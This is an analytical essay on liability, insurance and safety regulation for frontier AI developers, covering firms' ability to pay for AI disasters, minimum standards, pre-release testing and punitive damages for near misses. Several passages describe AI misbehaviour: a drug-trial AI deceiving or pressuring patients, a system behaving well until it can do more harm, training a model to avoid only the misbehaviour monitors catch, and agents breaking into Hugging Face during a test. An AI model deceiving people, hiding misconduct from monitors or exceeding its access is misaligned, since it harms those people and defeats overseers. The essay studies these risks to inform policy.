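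Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, now passes the test easily. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a close reading of the company's share-offering documents, put its money on hand in October at $131 billion. In November the company sold shares to the public for a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Anthropic (2026) had announced that existing shareholders would sell only 3 per cent of the shares in the offering, so nearly all of the proceeds should have gone to the company. That would bring its money on hand to about $210 billion, more than ten times what the test requires.

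However, Mowshowitz also counts about $800 billion that Anthropic has committed to spend on computing power. If Anthropic failed, its suppliers could claim for the broken contracts and would probably rank equally with accident victims. Suppose that victims claimed $1,000 billion, that suppliers claimed $400 billion after reselling capacity, and that Anthropic had $200 billion left to pay them all. Victims would get about 14 cents on the dollar, compared with 20 cents if there were no supplier claims.

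OpenAI depends more on its investors. The newsletter Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, gives its audited 2025 results, which became public through press reports, as revenue of $13.07 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. In the third quarter of 2026 it took in $10 billion and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). A $20 billion judgment would cost about as much as two quarters of losses at that rate. Investors have been covering losses on that scale, and they valued the company at $852 billion in the funding round that Ad Hoc News (2026) reported in June. OpenAI could probably pay the judgment if they kept funding it, but Trout's doubt about how they would react to a disaster still applies.

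Google passes the test without outside help, because its parent, Alphabet, made a profit of $100 billion in 2024 alone, five times the amount required. xAI is a less clear case. Trout thought it better placed than other start-ups because it controlled a large supercomputer and had the backing of Elon Musk, the world's richest man. xAI now belongs to Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, which raised $75 billion in a share offering in June. But limited liability protects Musk's fortune, and it may protect SpaceX's money too if xAI remains a separate subsidiary.

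Small developers fall far short of being able to pay for a $20 billion accident. Investors valued Mistral, a French company, at about $6 billion in mid-2025, when its annualised sales were about $30 million. Character.AI's bankruptcy sales should raise about $45 million in cash, roughly 0.2 per cent of the $20 billion.

### Larger disasters

In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) argues that no AI firm could pay for a large enough catastrophe. He compares possible AI disasters with Hurricane Katrina, which did an estimated $125 billion of damage, and the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. The table compares Trout's $20 billion and these two losses with the value of each developer's shares.

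| Developer | Value of its shares | $20 billion loss | $125 billion loss | $16 trillion loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (mid-2025) | about $2 trillion | 1% of value | 6% of value | 8 times value |
| Anthropic (November 2026) | about $1.7 trillion | 1% of value | 7% of value | 9 times value |
| OpenAI (June 2026) | $852 billion | 2% of value | 15% of value | 19 times value |
| Mistral (mid-2025) | about $6 billion | 3 times value | 21 times value | 2,700 times value |

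Trout and Friedman largely agree about the companies' finances but have disasters of different sizes in mind. The largest developers could cover the damage from another Hurricane Katrina, but another pandemic would be beyond anyone's means.

A company's share value is a rough measure of its owners' stake, because it includes future profits as well as assets. If accident risk responds to care as it does in the running example, a strictly liable operator whose stake is a ninth of the harm runs about nine times the efficient risk. Anthropic would be in that position if the potential loss were the size of a pandemic's. Negligence law induces due care when the stake is at least about 37 per cent of the harm. That is $46 billion for a loss like Katrina's, which all but the smallest developers have, but $5.9 trillion for a pandemic.

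Victims can't count on a company's share value to cover their losses. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November, valuing the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*), and closed at just over $97 (Stan 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). In a few hours the company lost about $260 billion of value, more than all its cash. A disaster could reduce its value far more. Trout points out that much of a young developer's value lies in its algorithms and staff, and that California does not enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. In 2023 more than 700 OpenAI employees threatened to leave for Microsoft when the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman.

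A developer also has less reason to take care if it does not expect to be liable. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that courts have few precedents for deciding whether the company that trains a model or the one that uses it should pay when the model does harm. When liability is uncertain, even a rich operator spends too little on care, as in the earlier case where victims recover only half the time. For a company like Google, this uncertainty matters more than the size of its balance sheet.

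### What Anthropic told investors about its insurance

Anthropic disclosed in its share offering filing that its insurance "may not provide sufficient coverage" for the liabilities that AI incidents could create (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). It added that a catastrophe might cause losses beyond insurers' capacity or expertise (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*).

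Statements like these are weak evidence about the size of the danger. American companies list every risk they can think of when they sell shares, partly because a warning makes it harder for disappointed investors to sue. But the filing also reported past and present liabilities. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, notes that insurance did not cover all of a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Anthropic has also given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover certain losses of other parties without limit. If a large accident triggered these promises, their holders would compete with injured strangers for the same money.

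The disclosure fits what Trout found about the industry. Existing policies almost always exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and some insurers have begun to exclude AI as well. The limit on any one claim is also usually far below the policy's total. Anthropic has enough cash that it could still pay victims of a $20 billion accident despite a gap in its cover, but the same gap at a small developer would very likely leave victims unpaid.

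### Planning horizons and the race for customers

Trout thinks many AI start-ups, like the least careful firms in Evans and Gilpatric's model, fear poor profits more than liability, because a start-up that stops growing can lose its investors within months, whereas a catastrophe may never happen. The description still fits OpenAI, whose operating loss in the third quarter was larger than its revenue.

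Anthropic is further from failure. By Mowshowitz's estimate, it had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, and its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion. But its computing commitments equal about twelve years of revenue at that rate, so it must keep growing quickly to meet them. A profitable company can therefore face the same pressure as one that is short of cash.

Competition can also reduce care, even among operators that can pay for all the harm they do. Suppose that in the running example an operator with $1,000 million competes for a market worth $500 million, and each million dollars of safety work delays its product and lowers its chance of winning by one percentage point. Each million dollars of care then costs the owners $6 million, including $5 million in expected losses from the delay. They therefore spend only $2.8 million on care, and the accident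 probability is 0.6 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent. A judgment-proof operator with $167 million and no rival would choose the same level. If a rival would serve the customers equally well, society does not lose the $500 million, so the efficient level of care is still $4.6 million. Requiring the operator to hold more money would not help, because it can already pay for the harm.

Anthropic's public statements suggest that it sees a similar trade-off. According to EconoTimes, it warned in its filing that additional safety testing could affect its competitive position. Bloomberg Law's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that in June Anthropic suggested the world might benefit from slower AI development if its global peers agreed and somebody could enforce the agreement. Mowshowitz reads the October filing as saying that Anthropic will not slow down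 alone. Any leader has reason to worry about its position. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put Anthropic ahead in June but said the lead could be fleeting, since Google had just announced plans to raise $80 billion for AI expansion.

Competition does encourage some kinds of safety work. AI models often present false statements as fact, and developers spend heavily on reducing this because a more reliable model would win customers. Work on preventing a rare catastrophe brings in few customers, and, as Friedman notes, rivals can copy a safety technique once a developer has released it. Suppose a technique costs $3 million to develop and would save each of five developers $1 million in expected accident costs. Together they would gain $2 million, but none would pay for it alone.

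Trout offers three signs that developers neglect catastrophic risks. Journalists reported that leading companies had rushed tests for dangerous abilities or run them only after releasing a model. OpenAI disbanded the team it had set up to work on controlling AI systems more capable than people. In one survey, 70 per cent of machine-learning researchers thought safety research should have higher priority. This evidence dates from 2025 or earlier, and none of it measures spending. A company can disband a team and give its work to others, and researchers may want more of almost any kind of research. The evidence is consistent with underinvestment but gives little indication of how large the shortfall is.

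Anthropic's governance may make it less short-sighted. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company and can elect a majority of its directors. The seven founders control 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters through a special share that pays them nothing. Investors who dislike a fall in quarterly profit therefore cannot easily replace the management. The company must also balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects. But Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware, where only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty, so an injured outsider cannot. Mowshowitz considers the trust a good governance body but not a safety body, and thinks the founders and employees together could overrule it.

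### Appetite for risk and its counterweights

AI developers have several features that make risk-taking attractive. Venture capital funds own shares in many start-ups, so they favour fast growth and bold bets. Trout adds that founders of technology companies tend to be more optimistic and more tolerant of risk than other people. The leading developers also expect very large rewards for whichever company first builds a much more capable system.

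Some founders go ahead even though they are aware of the danger. Friedman reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of an AI catastrophe at between 10 and 25 per cent. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". People who hold such views can still go ahead if they think others will build the technology anyway. Musk has said that he dragged his feet on AI and humanoid robots until he concluded that they were coming with or without him, and that he would rather take part than watch. If five developers run equal and independent risks, one that withdraws removes only about a fifth of the danger and gives up all its profits.

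A founder's stated concern about safety is therefore an uncertain counterweight. It may lead the founder to spend more on safety than liability alone would justify, and Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's filing understates how much the company would give up for safety. But it may also persuade the founder that the world is better off if the most careful company wins, which is a reason to move faster.

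Future profits are a stronger reason for caution, at least on paper. Anthropic's shares are worth about eight times its cash, so its owners stand to lose far more than a court could seize if an accident would destroy those profits. Trout doubts that it always would. Both parties in Washington increasingly treat AI developers as vital to the economy and national security, so the government may rescue them after a disaster. He also notes that the public might instead demand strict new rules, and owners would then lose a great deal.

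Trout expects that Altman and Musk would not behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash at all times. He concludes that something besides thin assets must also be at work. His expectation is plausible, but it does not contradict the theory. Investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion when he wrote, and an owner who already has that much to lose would probably not change much because of another $20 billion.

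The evidence so far suggests that concern for reputation may do little to make AI companies careful. The studies of share prices found that companies lose reputation mainly by harming customers, and a company whose AI agent breaks into a stranger's system has not necessarily harmed its customers. Anthropic disclosed a breach of its own in the autumn, and in October a federal task force responded by warning developers to report and repair such incidents. Six weeks later investors paid $83 a share for the company, more than the $70 to $78 it had planned to ask. They might have paid more without the breach, but it did not stop them from buying.

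A very large accident could be different, because the whole industry might suffer. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, public and regulatory hostility cut the profits of American nuclear operators that had nothing to do with it. Even then, each developer would have too little reason to be careful. If a disaster caused by any one of five equal-sized developers would cost each of them $100 million in future profits, each would consider only its own $100 million when deciding how careful to be, and ignore the $400 million the others would lose.

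### Firms that use other companies' models

Most businesses that run AI systems did not train them. Eastland describes Wall Street firms, retailers and airlines using AI agents in more and more of their operations. Many smaller firms rent access to a developer's model or run an open-weight model, which anyone can download. These firms are operators too, and the judgment-proof argument fits them much better than it fits Google or Anthropic. A ten-person company may have a few hundred thousand dollars in the bank, but the damage its agent could do depends on the agent's abilities and what it can access, and hardly at all on the company's size. In the running example, an operator with $10 million or less spends nothing on care.

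How much this matters depends on who can prevent the accident. Suppose only the developer can, for instance by training its model to refuse dangerous tasks. If the law held only a small deploying firm liable, the developer would have no financial reason to spend anything on prevention, and the accident probability would stay at 10 per cent. If the law charged the developer half of the $1,000 million, a developer able to pay would spend $3.9 million and cut the probability to 0.2 per cent. Trout sees growing agreement among scholars that developers can usually prevent accidents more cheaply than the firms using their models.

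The deploying firm controls other precautions, such as limiting which accounts an agent can open or having a person approve its payments. Suing the developer doesn't directly make the firm take these precautions, but a developer that expects to pay damages can require them in its contracts, as a lender does with covenants. It can also monitor how customers use the model and cut off those who ignore the conditions.

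Developers have already taken on some of their customers' liabilities. Microsoft, OpenAI and Adobe each promised in 2023 to protect business customers from certain copyright claims. Such promises move the cost from a customer that may be unable to pay to a developer that can, but they don't cover the damage an AI agent does to somebody else's computer system.

Open-weight models are the hardest case. Once a developer has published a model, it cannot see who is using it or withdraw it, and it may earn nothing from most users. The developer can still make the model safer before release, but a small firm that later removes those safeguards may be unable to pay for an accident and may have no supplier with a reason to check on it.

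## Minimum safety levels set before any accident

When operators have too little to lose for liability to make them careful, a government can set a minimum safety level, which is the care the law requires before and during operation, whether or not an accident happens. Examples include speed limits and rules that make factories filter their smoke.

Under strict liability, the operator with $50 million in the running example spends $1.6 million on care, and care and expected harm together cost $21.6 million. A legal minimum of $4.6 million reduces the total to $5.6 million, the lowest possible. A minimum can help even if the regulator sets it at the wrong level. Requiring either $3 million or $8 million of care brings the total to about $8.0 million. Society would be worse off than with liability alone only if the minimum exceeded about $21.6 million. The margin for error is this wide because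 care is so cheap in the example. Where safety is more expensive, setting the wrong minimum also costs more.

### Comparing regulation with liability

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) lists four factors that determine whether liability or regulation controls a risk better: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

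To set the right minimum, a regulator has to know what precautions cost and how much harm they prevent. The operator generally knows this better, which is a reason to prefer strict liability, since it leaves the choice of precautions to the operator. But regulators sometimes know more, and a minimum can then correct for an operator that underestimates the danger.

The case for regulation is stronger when the harm is much larger than the operator's assets, or when the operator might escape a lawsuit. Shavell gives the example of people who breathe an invisible, odourless carcinogen without knowing it. Delay also strengthens the case. The operator with $1,000 million whose accident does its harm 20 years later also spends only $1.6 million on precautions, but an inspector can check those precautions this year.

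Liability costs less to administer than regulation when accidents are rare, because courts act only after harm has happened. If a thousand operators taking efficient care cause one accident between them on average, a regulator still has to monitor all of them. The regulator can save money by checking a random sample, or by setting rules that are easy to check, such as a required chimney height.

Shavell concluded that societies broadly choose as these considerations suggest, leaving ordinary accidents mostly to liability and directly regulating hazards to health and the environment. Advanced AI is harder to classify. The damage from a disaster could exceed any developer's assets, which favours regulation, but Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, expect governments to know little about the risks of a new AI capability until it is already entrenched.

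### Why fines work when damages do not

A regulator can fine an operator for taking too little care even if no accident has happened, and the fine can be far smaller than the harm an accident would cause.

Suppose the figures in the running example are yearly, the law requires $4.6 million of care, and the fine for spending less is $50 million, which is everything the operator has. If the operator complies, its expected cost is $4.65 million, which is the care plus a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing its $50 million in an accident. If it spends only $1.6 million, its expected cost is $2.6 million plus expected fines. Cheating therefore saves it about $2.05 million a year before fines, and a yearly detection chance of about 4 per cent is enough to cancel the saving.

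This operator would lose the same $50 million in an accident as it would from the fine. But skimping raises the chance of an accident by less than two percentage points, too little to deter the operator, whereas the regulator can raise the chance of a fine by inspecting more often. The fine also works on the rich operator whose accident causes harm after 20 years, because that operator saves the same $2.05 million by cheating and would be fined while its present managers are still in their jobs.

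Fines are a weak deterrent for very poor operators. An operator with $10 million that would otherwise spend nothing on care saves $3.6 million by cheating, so the chance of detection has to be about 36 per cent to deter it. An operator with less than $4.6 million cannot afford the required care at all, and the regulator can only stop it from operating. The threat of closure also strongly deters profitable operators. If the operator with $50 million also has future profits worth $200 million, and would lose both if caught, a detection chance of about a quarter of 1 per cent is enough.

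The regulator still has to be good at detecting unsafe conduct. Bova and colleagues modelled a system in which governments license private firms to check AI companies. Some companies develop their systems safely only if they see that the checker has invested in good tools. If the government pays checkers only for the violations they catch, a checker good enough to deter violations earns nothing, so checkers stop investing. Bova and colleagues recommend paying checkers unless they miss unsafe conduct that they should have found. This works only if the government can find out what they missed.

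### What a minimum level leaves out

A minimum level controls care but not the activity level, because an operator that meets it doesn't pay for all the remaining harm. With a minimum of $4.6 million, the $50 million operator goes ahead with any project worth more than $4.65 million to it, although each project costs society $5.6 million. The $5 million project therefore still goes ahead, as it does when an operator takes due care under negligence. The loss is $0.6 million, much less than the $16.6 million lost when only strict liability applies. The loss would be large for an activity that stays dangerous after every sensible precaution, and the regulator would have to decide whether to allow it at all.

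Rules can also produce paperwork instead of safety, because an inspector can check a document more easily than the attentiveness of a night shift. If half of the required $4.6 million is spent on records that prevent nothing, the accident probability is 1 per cent and the total cost is $14.6 million. If all of it is spent on such records, the operator with $50 million still voluntarily spends $1.6 million on real care, and the total cost is $26.2 million, more than with no rule.

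A single safety standard also has to cover firms that pose different risks. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, studied a regulator that knows how much harm firms could do on average but cannot tell one firm from another. The regulator's best single standard is the level of care that suits a firm of average danger, so safer firms spend too much on care and more dangerous firms spend too little.

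Suppose half the firms in an industry could do $1,000 million of harm and the other half $200 million. Efficient care costs $4.6 million for each of the more dangerous firms and $3.0 million for each of the safer ones. The best single standard is $4.1 million, which gives an average total cost of $5.1 million per firm, compared with $4.8 million if every firm took its own efficient level of care. Strict liability lets firms adjust their care to their own risks, but only if they can pay for the harm they cause. If all the firms have the same assets, liability alone does better than the standard when those assets exceed about $400 million, and worse below that.

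### Adding liability to regulation

Shavell found that combining a minimum safety standard with liability is generally better than using either alone, with two exceptions. Liability adds nothing if firms are so poor, or so unlikely to be sued, that it would never lead any of them to exceed the standard. The standard is unnecessary if firms can always pay damages and are always sued.

In the industry just described, suppose that half of the firms of each kind have $1,000 million and half have $50 million. The average total cost per firm is $9.2 million with liability alone, $5.09 million with the best single standard alone and $5.03 million with both. With both, the regulator can lower the standard from $4.1 million to $3.8 million, because liability already leads the rich, dangerous firms to spend $4.6 million.

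That gain is only about $60,000 per firm, but liability matters more when the regulator makes a mistake. If the regulator sets the minimum at $3 million, a firm with $1,000 million in assets that could do $1,000 million of harm still spends $4.6 million on safety, so the total of safety spending and expected harm is $5.6 million instead of $8.0 million. Liability does not make up for the mistake if the firm has only $50 million.

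Patrick Schmitz, in *On the Joint Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (2000), argued that differences in wealth between firms can justify using both liability and regulation, as they do in this example. Charles Kolstad, Thomas Ulen and Gary Johnson, in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (1990), considered firms that are unsure what standard of care a court would apply. Such firms may take too little care, which a regulatory minimum can correct. Their paper, too, found that the minimum should be lower than efficient care when firms are also liable.

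### Testing AI systems before release

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) applies this combination to AI. In its model, a developer chooses how much its system differs from existing ones. A more novel system is more useful, but its side effects are more uncertain. The developer can release the system to everybody at once or first test it on a small group, which reveals exactly how harmful it is. The developer suffers from the side effects like anyone else but ignores the harm to others.

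If the government's only power is to refuse products that tests show to be harmful on balance, the developer still chooses too novel a system, because it keeps the profit and bears only a small part of the harm. Full liability solves this without any approval process, because the developer then has the same aims as society.

Limited liability brings the problem back. In this model, it means that the developer can't lose more than its revenue from the product. Suppose a system would earn $10 million in its first year and has an even chance of doing $40 million of harm to other people or none. Releasing it immediately would cost society a net $10 million on average. But the developer would pay only $10 million if the harm occurred, or $5 million on average, so it expects to gain $5 million and skips the test.

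Once the developer knows how harmful the system is, the cap no longer distorts its choice. If the harm is $40 million, the developer would hand over all its revenue and still suffer its own share of the side effects, so it withdraws the product. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore propose combining compulsory testing with liability, which leads to the right decisions whenever testing is worthwhile. The drawback is that testing unnecessarily delays systems that were safe enough to release immediately.

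The result depends on a test that does no harm and misses nothing. But tests can do harm, as when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during one. Tests can also miss rare disasters. If a system has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing an accident in each trial, there is about a 90% chance that a hundred trials will produce no accident. The proposal therefore works better for harm that appears soon and often, such as fraud that a tool makes easier, than for catastrophes.

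### Rules for the developer and for the firm that adapts its model

A regulator also has to decide which company must meet the standard. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general model and a second firm that adapts it for a particular use. The developer first brings the model to some level of safety, and the second firm can then raise it. A safer product earns more, and the two firms share the revenue. Each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds.

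The table applies their formulas to two firms that split the revenue equally, when one unit of safety earns one unit of money.

| Legal minimum | Safety added by developer | Final safety | Developer's profit | Adapting firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.40 for the adapting firm only | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.49 for the adapting firm only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
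| 0.50 for the developer, 1.00 for the adapting firm | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Without rules, each firm adds 0.25 and the product reaches a safety level of 0.50. If a minimum of 0.40 applies to the adapting firm alone, the developer spends nothing on safety because it knows that its partner will have to reach that level anyway. The adapting firm stops at the minimum, so the product is less safe than without the rule. Laufer and colleagues prove that, as long as both firms get part of the revenue, there is always some minimum just below the unregulated level that backfires in this way, while a minimum at or above the unregulated level cannot do so.

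Minimum safety levels for both firms can make the product safer and raise both firms' profits. Each firm would do more for safety if it could count on the other to do the same, but without a law the adapting firm would cut back once the developer had done its part.

In this model customers pay for safety, so it describes harm to strangers less well than risks that a firm's own customers notice. It also leaves out accidents and bankruptcies, but the developer's motive for cutting back doesn't depend on either, and a small adapting firm left with almost no profit is likely to become judgment-proof.

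### Capping the risk or fixing the effort

The $4.6 million minimum regulates effort. A regulator could instead regulate results, for example by requiring that the accident probability not exceed 0.1 per cent. The two rules are equivalent only if the regulator knows how well care works. If each dollar of care is half as effective as in the running example, an operator following the effort rule still spends $4.6 million, but the accident probability is 1 per cent. To meet the results rule, the operator has to spend $9.2 million.

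*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) compares two rules for a company developing advanced AI. The company divides its computing power among serving customers, building stronger models and safety research, and nobody knows how productive the safety research is. One rule caps the chance, in any month, that people permanently lose control of AI. The other fixes the share of computing power for each use. The cap holds the monthly risk steady, so development takes longer if safety research is unproductive. Fixed shares determine how long development takes but let the risk vary.

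Gan takes his figures from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. At full speed, the company needs 18 months to get from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe on the way. A rival would catch up if the company took over a year longer than that, so development can take 30 months at most.

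Without safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows. Even if the company put all its computing power into safety research, the risk would halve only every 2.9 months, so bringing it under the cap would take about 17 months. If safety research is less than 57 per cent as productive as Gan assumes, no rule can meet both the cap and the deadline.

Gan proposes that the company spend the first year entirely on safety research. Its computing power grows during that year, so it can then develop models at the original speed with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. The rest goes to safety research. This keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69 per cent as productive as he assumes. At that level the chance of catastrophe is 8 per cent, but customers receive nothing for 30 months. Gan does not know whether any policy would work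 if safety research is between 57 and 69 per cent as productive as he assumes.

Under a fixed-share rule, the company in one example gives 25 per cent of its computing power to safety research and 7.7 per cent to building stronger models. It finishes in 30 months however productive the research is. If the research achieves nothing, the chance of catastrophe is 5.4 percentage points higher than at full speed, because the company spends longer running dangerous systems. The cap, by contrast, delays development by 25 months if the research is half as productive as assumed, and a government afraid of losing its lead might well abandon the cap.

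The figures are judgments rather than estimates. Gan assumes that the company obeys and that the regulator can measure the monthly risk, which nobody can do yet. Shares of computing power are easier to observe, although a company could label work on stronger models as safety research.

### Duties in Europe, California and New York

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a real minimum. Since August 2025 it has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce any risks they pose to society at large, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties by demanding further measures, restricting sales of a model or imposing a fine. The largest fine is 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three per cent of OpenAI's 2025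 revenue is about $390 million.

But the Act does not set a maximum level of risk. Under the voluntary code of practice that accompanies it, developers choose their own limits and explain them to the Commission. The Act does control the activity level for a few uses of AI, such as certain kinds of social scoring, by banning them.

American federal officials have leaned towards liability, while California and New York have passed their own laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly applies to developers with revenue above $500 million a year that train models with very large amounts of computing power. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. The law makes a company's own promises enforceable but does not set a level of safety, so a company that promises less has less to comply with. The penalty is at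 most $1 million per violation. In the running example, where skimping on safety saves $2.05 million a year, one such penalty a year would not deter an operator even if the state always caught the operator.

New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The state legislature's original bill would have set a minimum safety level, though a vague one, by forbidding developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version dropped that ban and largely follows California's approach. Developers must publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours, and penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

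Like California, New York requires safety plans only from companies with more than $500 million in revenue. A developer the size of Mistral in mid-2025 would not need one in either state, nor would a small firm that runs someone else's model.

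## Liability rules when the operator cannot pay

Victims can still sue the small firms that the California and New York laws leave out, but raising damages does not make a firm more careful if it already stands to lose everything it has. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people, which would bankrupt its developer. A change in liability can help only if it makes the firm pay in some other case, or makes someone with more to lose pay as well.

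### Punitive damages for near misses

Punitive damages are money that a court awards on top of compensation, to punish the defendant and deter others. Weil, an American law professor, wants courts to award them when an AI system does modest harm in a way that suggests a much larger danger. In his example, an AI system running a trial of a risky drug cannot recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives or pressures people into taking part, and some of them fall ill and sue. Neither the drug company nor the developer wanted the system to do this. A more cunning system might have behaved well until it had a chance to do far more damage. Weil would make the defendant pay for having run that risk, as well as for the patients' injuries.

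His formula, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives each victim punitive damages of

S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA)

N is the expected harm that no court could make the defendant pay for, estimated as of when it trained or released the system. CP is the victim's ordinary compensation, and CT is the total expected harm that courts can compensate. The last fraction increases the award for victims whose injuries are closely tied to the risk of disaster.

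Suppose the operator with $50 million in the running example causes an average of 20 small accidents for every disaster, and each small accident does $1 million of harm. At efficient care, the chance of a disaster is 0.1 per cent and the chance of a small accident is 2 per cent. N is 0.1 per cent of the $950 million that a disaster would leave unpaid, or $950,000. CT is 2 per cent of $1 million, or $20,000. N is 47.5 times CT, so the victims of a small accident get $47.5 million on top of their $1 million, which the operator can just afford. Counting both small accidents and the disaster, the operator now minimises x + 102·e^(−x) and spends $4.6 million on care, the efficient amount.

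The chance of a disaster cancels out of this calculation because it affects N and CT equally. The court needs to know only how much harm a disaster would do and how many small accidents to expect for each disaster. But Weil suggests measuring CT by the harm the system has done, since the company would withdraw it after it misbehaved. In the example, that would cut the punitive award from $47.5 million to $950,000, and the operator would still pay it only one time in fifty. Weil's measure works only if small accidents are almost certain.

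The method also works only if small accidents are much more common than disasters. Weil says that 1,000 "warning shots" for each catastrophe would let courts deal with harms up to 1,000 times what a firm can insure, whereas ten would probably be too few for the most extreme risks. If the operator had only five small accidents per disaster, it would owe $190 million for each but could pay only $50 million. It would then spend $3.4 million on care, which is less than the efficient amount but would reduce the chance of a disaster to 0.33 per cent, from 2 per cent under ordinary strict liability.

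Very large risks can still leave the operator unable to pay. Weil considers an AI system with a one-in-a-million chance of causing human extinction. If a court valued eight billion lives at $10 million each, the expected harm, N, would be $80 billion, which Anthropic could pay out of its cash. At a one-in-a-thousand chance, N would be $80 trillion, which no company could pay.

### Proof and perverse lessons

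These two estimates differ by a factor of a thousand, and experts could probably defend either for the same system. Weil suggests that specialist evaluators list the ways a system could cause a catastrophe, then estimate whether it is capable of each and whether it would do it. The sum of these estimates would be a minimum figure for N. Evaluators would have to use only what the defendant could have known before the accident. Juries would then choose from the range of reasonable estimates. No court has had to do anything quite like this, and evaluators are least reliable about the rare disasters that matter most here.

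American law would also have to change. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's summary of his proposal, names tight limits on punitive damages as one of two main faults in current law. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court held that the Constitution rarely allows punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation. The punitive award in the example is 47.5 times the compensation. If courts capped punitive damages at nine times the compensation, the operator would lose $10 million in each small accident and spend $3.2 million on care, twice what it spends without punitive damages.

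A more serious objection is that a firm might learn to prevent only the accidents that lead to lawsuits. Under Weil's rule, the operator's expected cost is $5.6 million. If it could eliminate the small accidents without making a disaster less likely, that cost would fall to $2.6 million, so it would pay up to $3.0 million to do this. The chance of a disaster would go back to 2 per cent, and nobody would get any warning. An AI developer might do this by training its system to avoid only the misbehaviour that monitors catch. Under the formula, a firm gets no credit for making small accidents rarer unless the disaster also becomes less likely, but a firm that eliminates or hides all its small accidents pays nothing.

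Hidden accidents are a particular worry with AI because much of what outsiders know about incidents comes from the companies themselves. Any of the 19 cases that OpenAI published could be used as evidence against it. ARI's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes the opposite approach, in which companies get immunity from lawsuits in return for outside audits and openness about their practices. Immunity removes the reason to hide accidents, but it also removes the reason to spend money preventing them, so prevention depends on what the auditor requires.

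### Liability for lenders

A court can also make someone other than the operator pay. In *United States v. Fleet Factors* (1990), an appeals court held that a lender could be liable for clean-up costs under the Superfund law if it had the capacity to influence how its borrower handled waste. The court expected lenders to respond by checking their borrowers' practices.

Pitchford (1995), in *How Liable Should a Lender Be?*, showed that making lenders liable for accidents can make accidents more frequent. A lender that may have to pay for an accident charges more for the loan. The borrower pays the extra charge only if no accident happens, because an accident takes everything the borrower has. The charge therefore reduces what the borrower gains by avoiding an accident. The taxi entrepreneur became careless for a similar reason when victims ranked ahead of the lender.

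Suppose an operator with $100 million in the running example takes out a loan, and the law makes the lender pay the $900 million of harm that the operator cannot. The lender can't see how much care the operator takes. Leaving aside repayment of the loan itself, it must charge about $10 million for this risk. The owner then has only $90 million to lose in an accident, instead of $100 million, so spending on care falls from $2.3 million to $2.2 million, and the chance of an accident rises from 1 to 1.1 per cent.

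The perverse effect is small in this case, and the charge also makes the owner give up projects worth less than their full cost to society. The owner now bears that full cost, about $13.3 million, compared with $3.3 million before. An operator with only $50 million could not get a loan, because the lender would expect it to take no care and would have to charge more than $100 million.

Pitchford concluded that making lenders pay for part of the harm works better than making them pay for all of it, and that requiring owners to put more of their own money into the firm works equally well. Boyer and Laffont (1995), in *Environmental Protection, Producer Insolvency and Lender Liability*, object that his model takes the owner's wealth as given. They argue that a lender facing a large bill would look for a richer owner, and that if the law required an owner who could pay for the whole accident,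 compensating victims would no longer conflict with preventing accidents.

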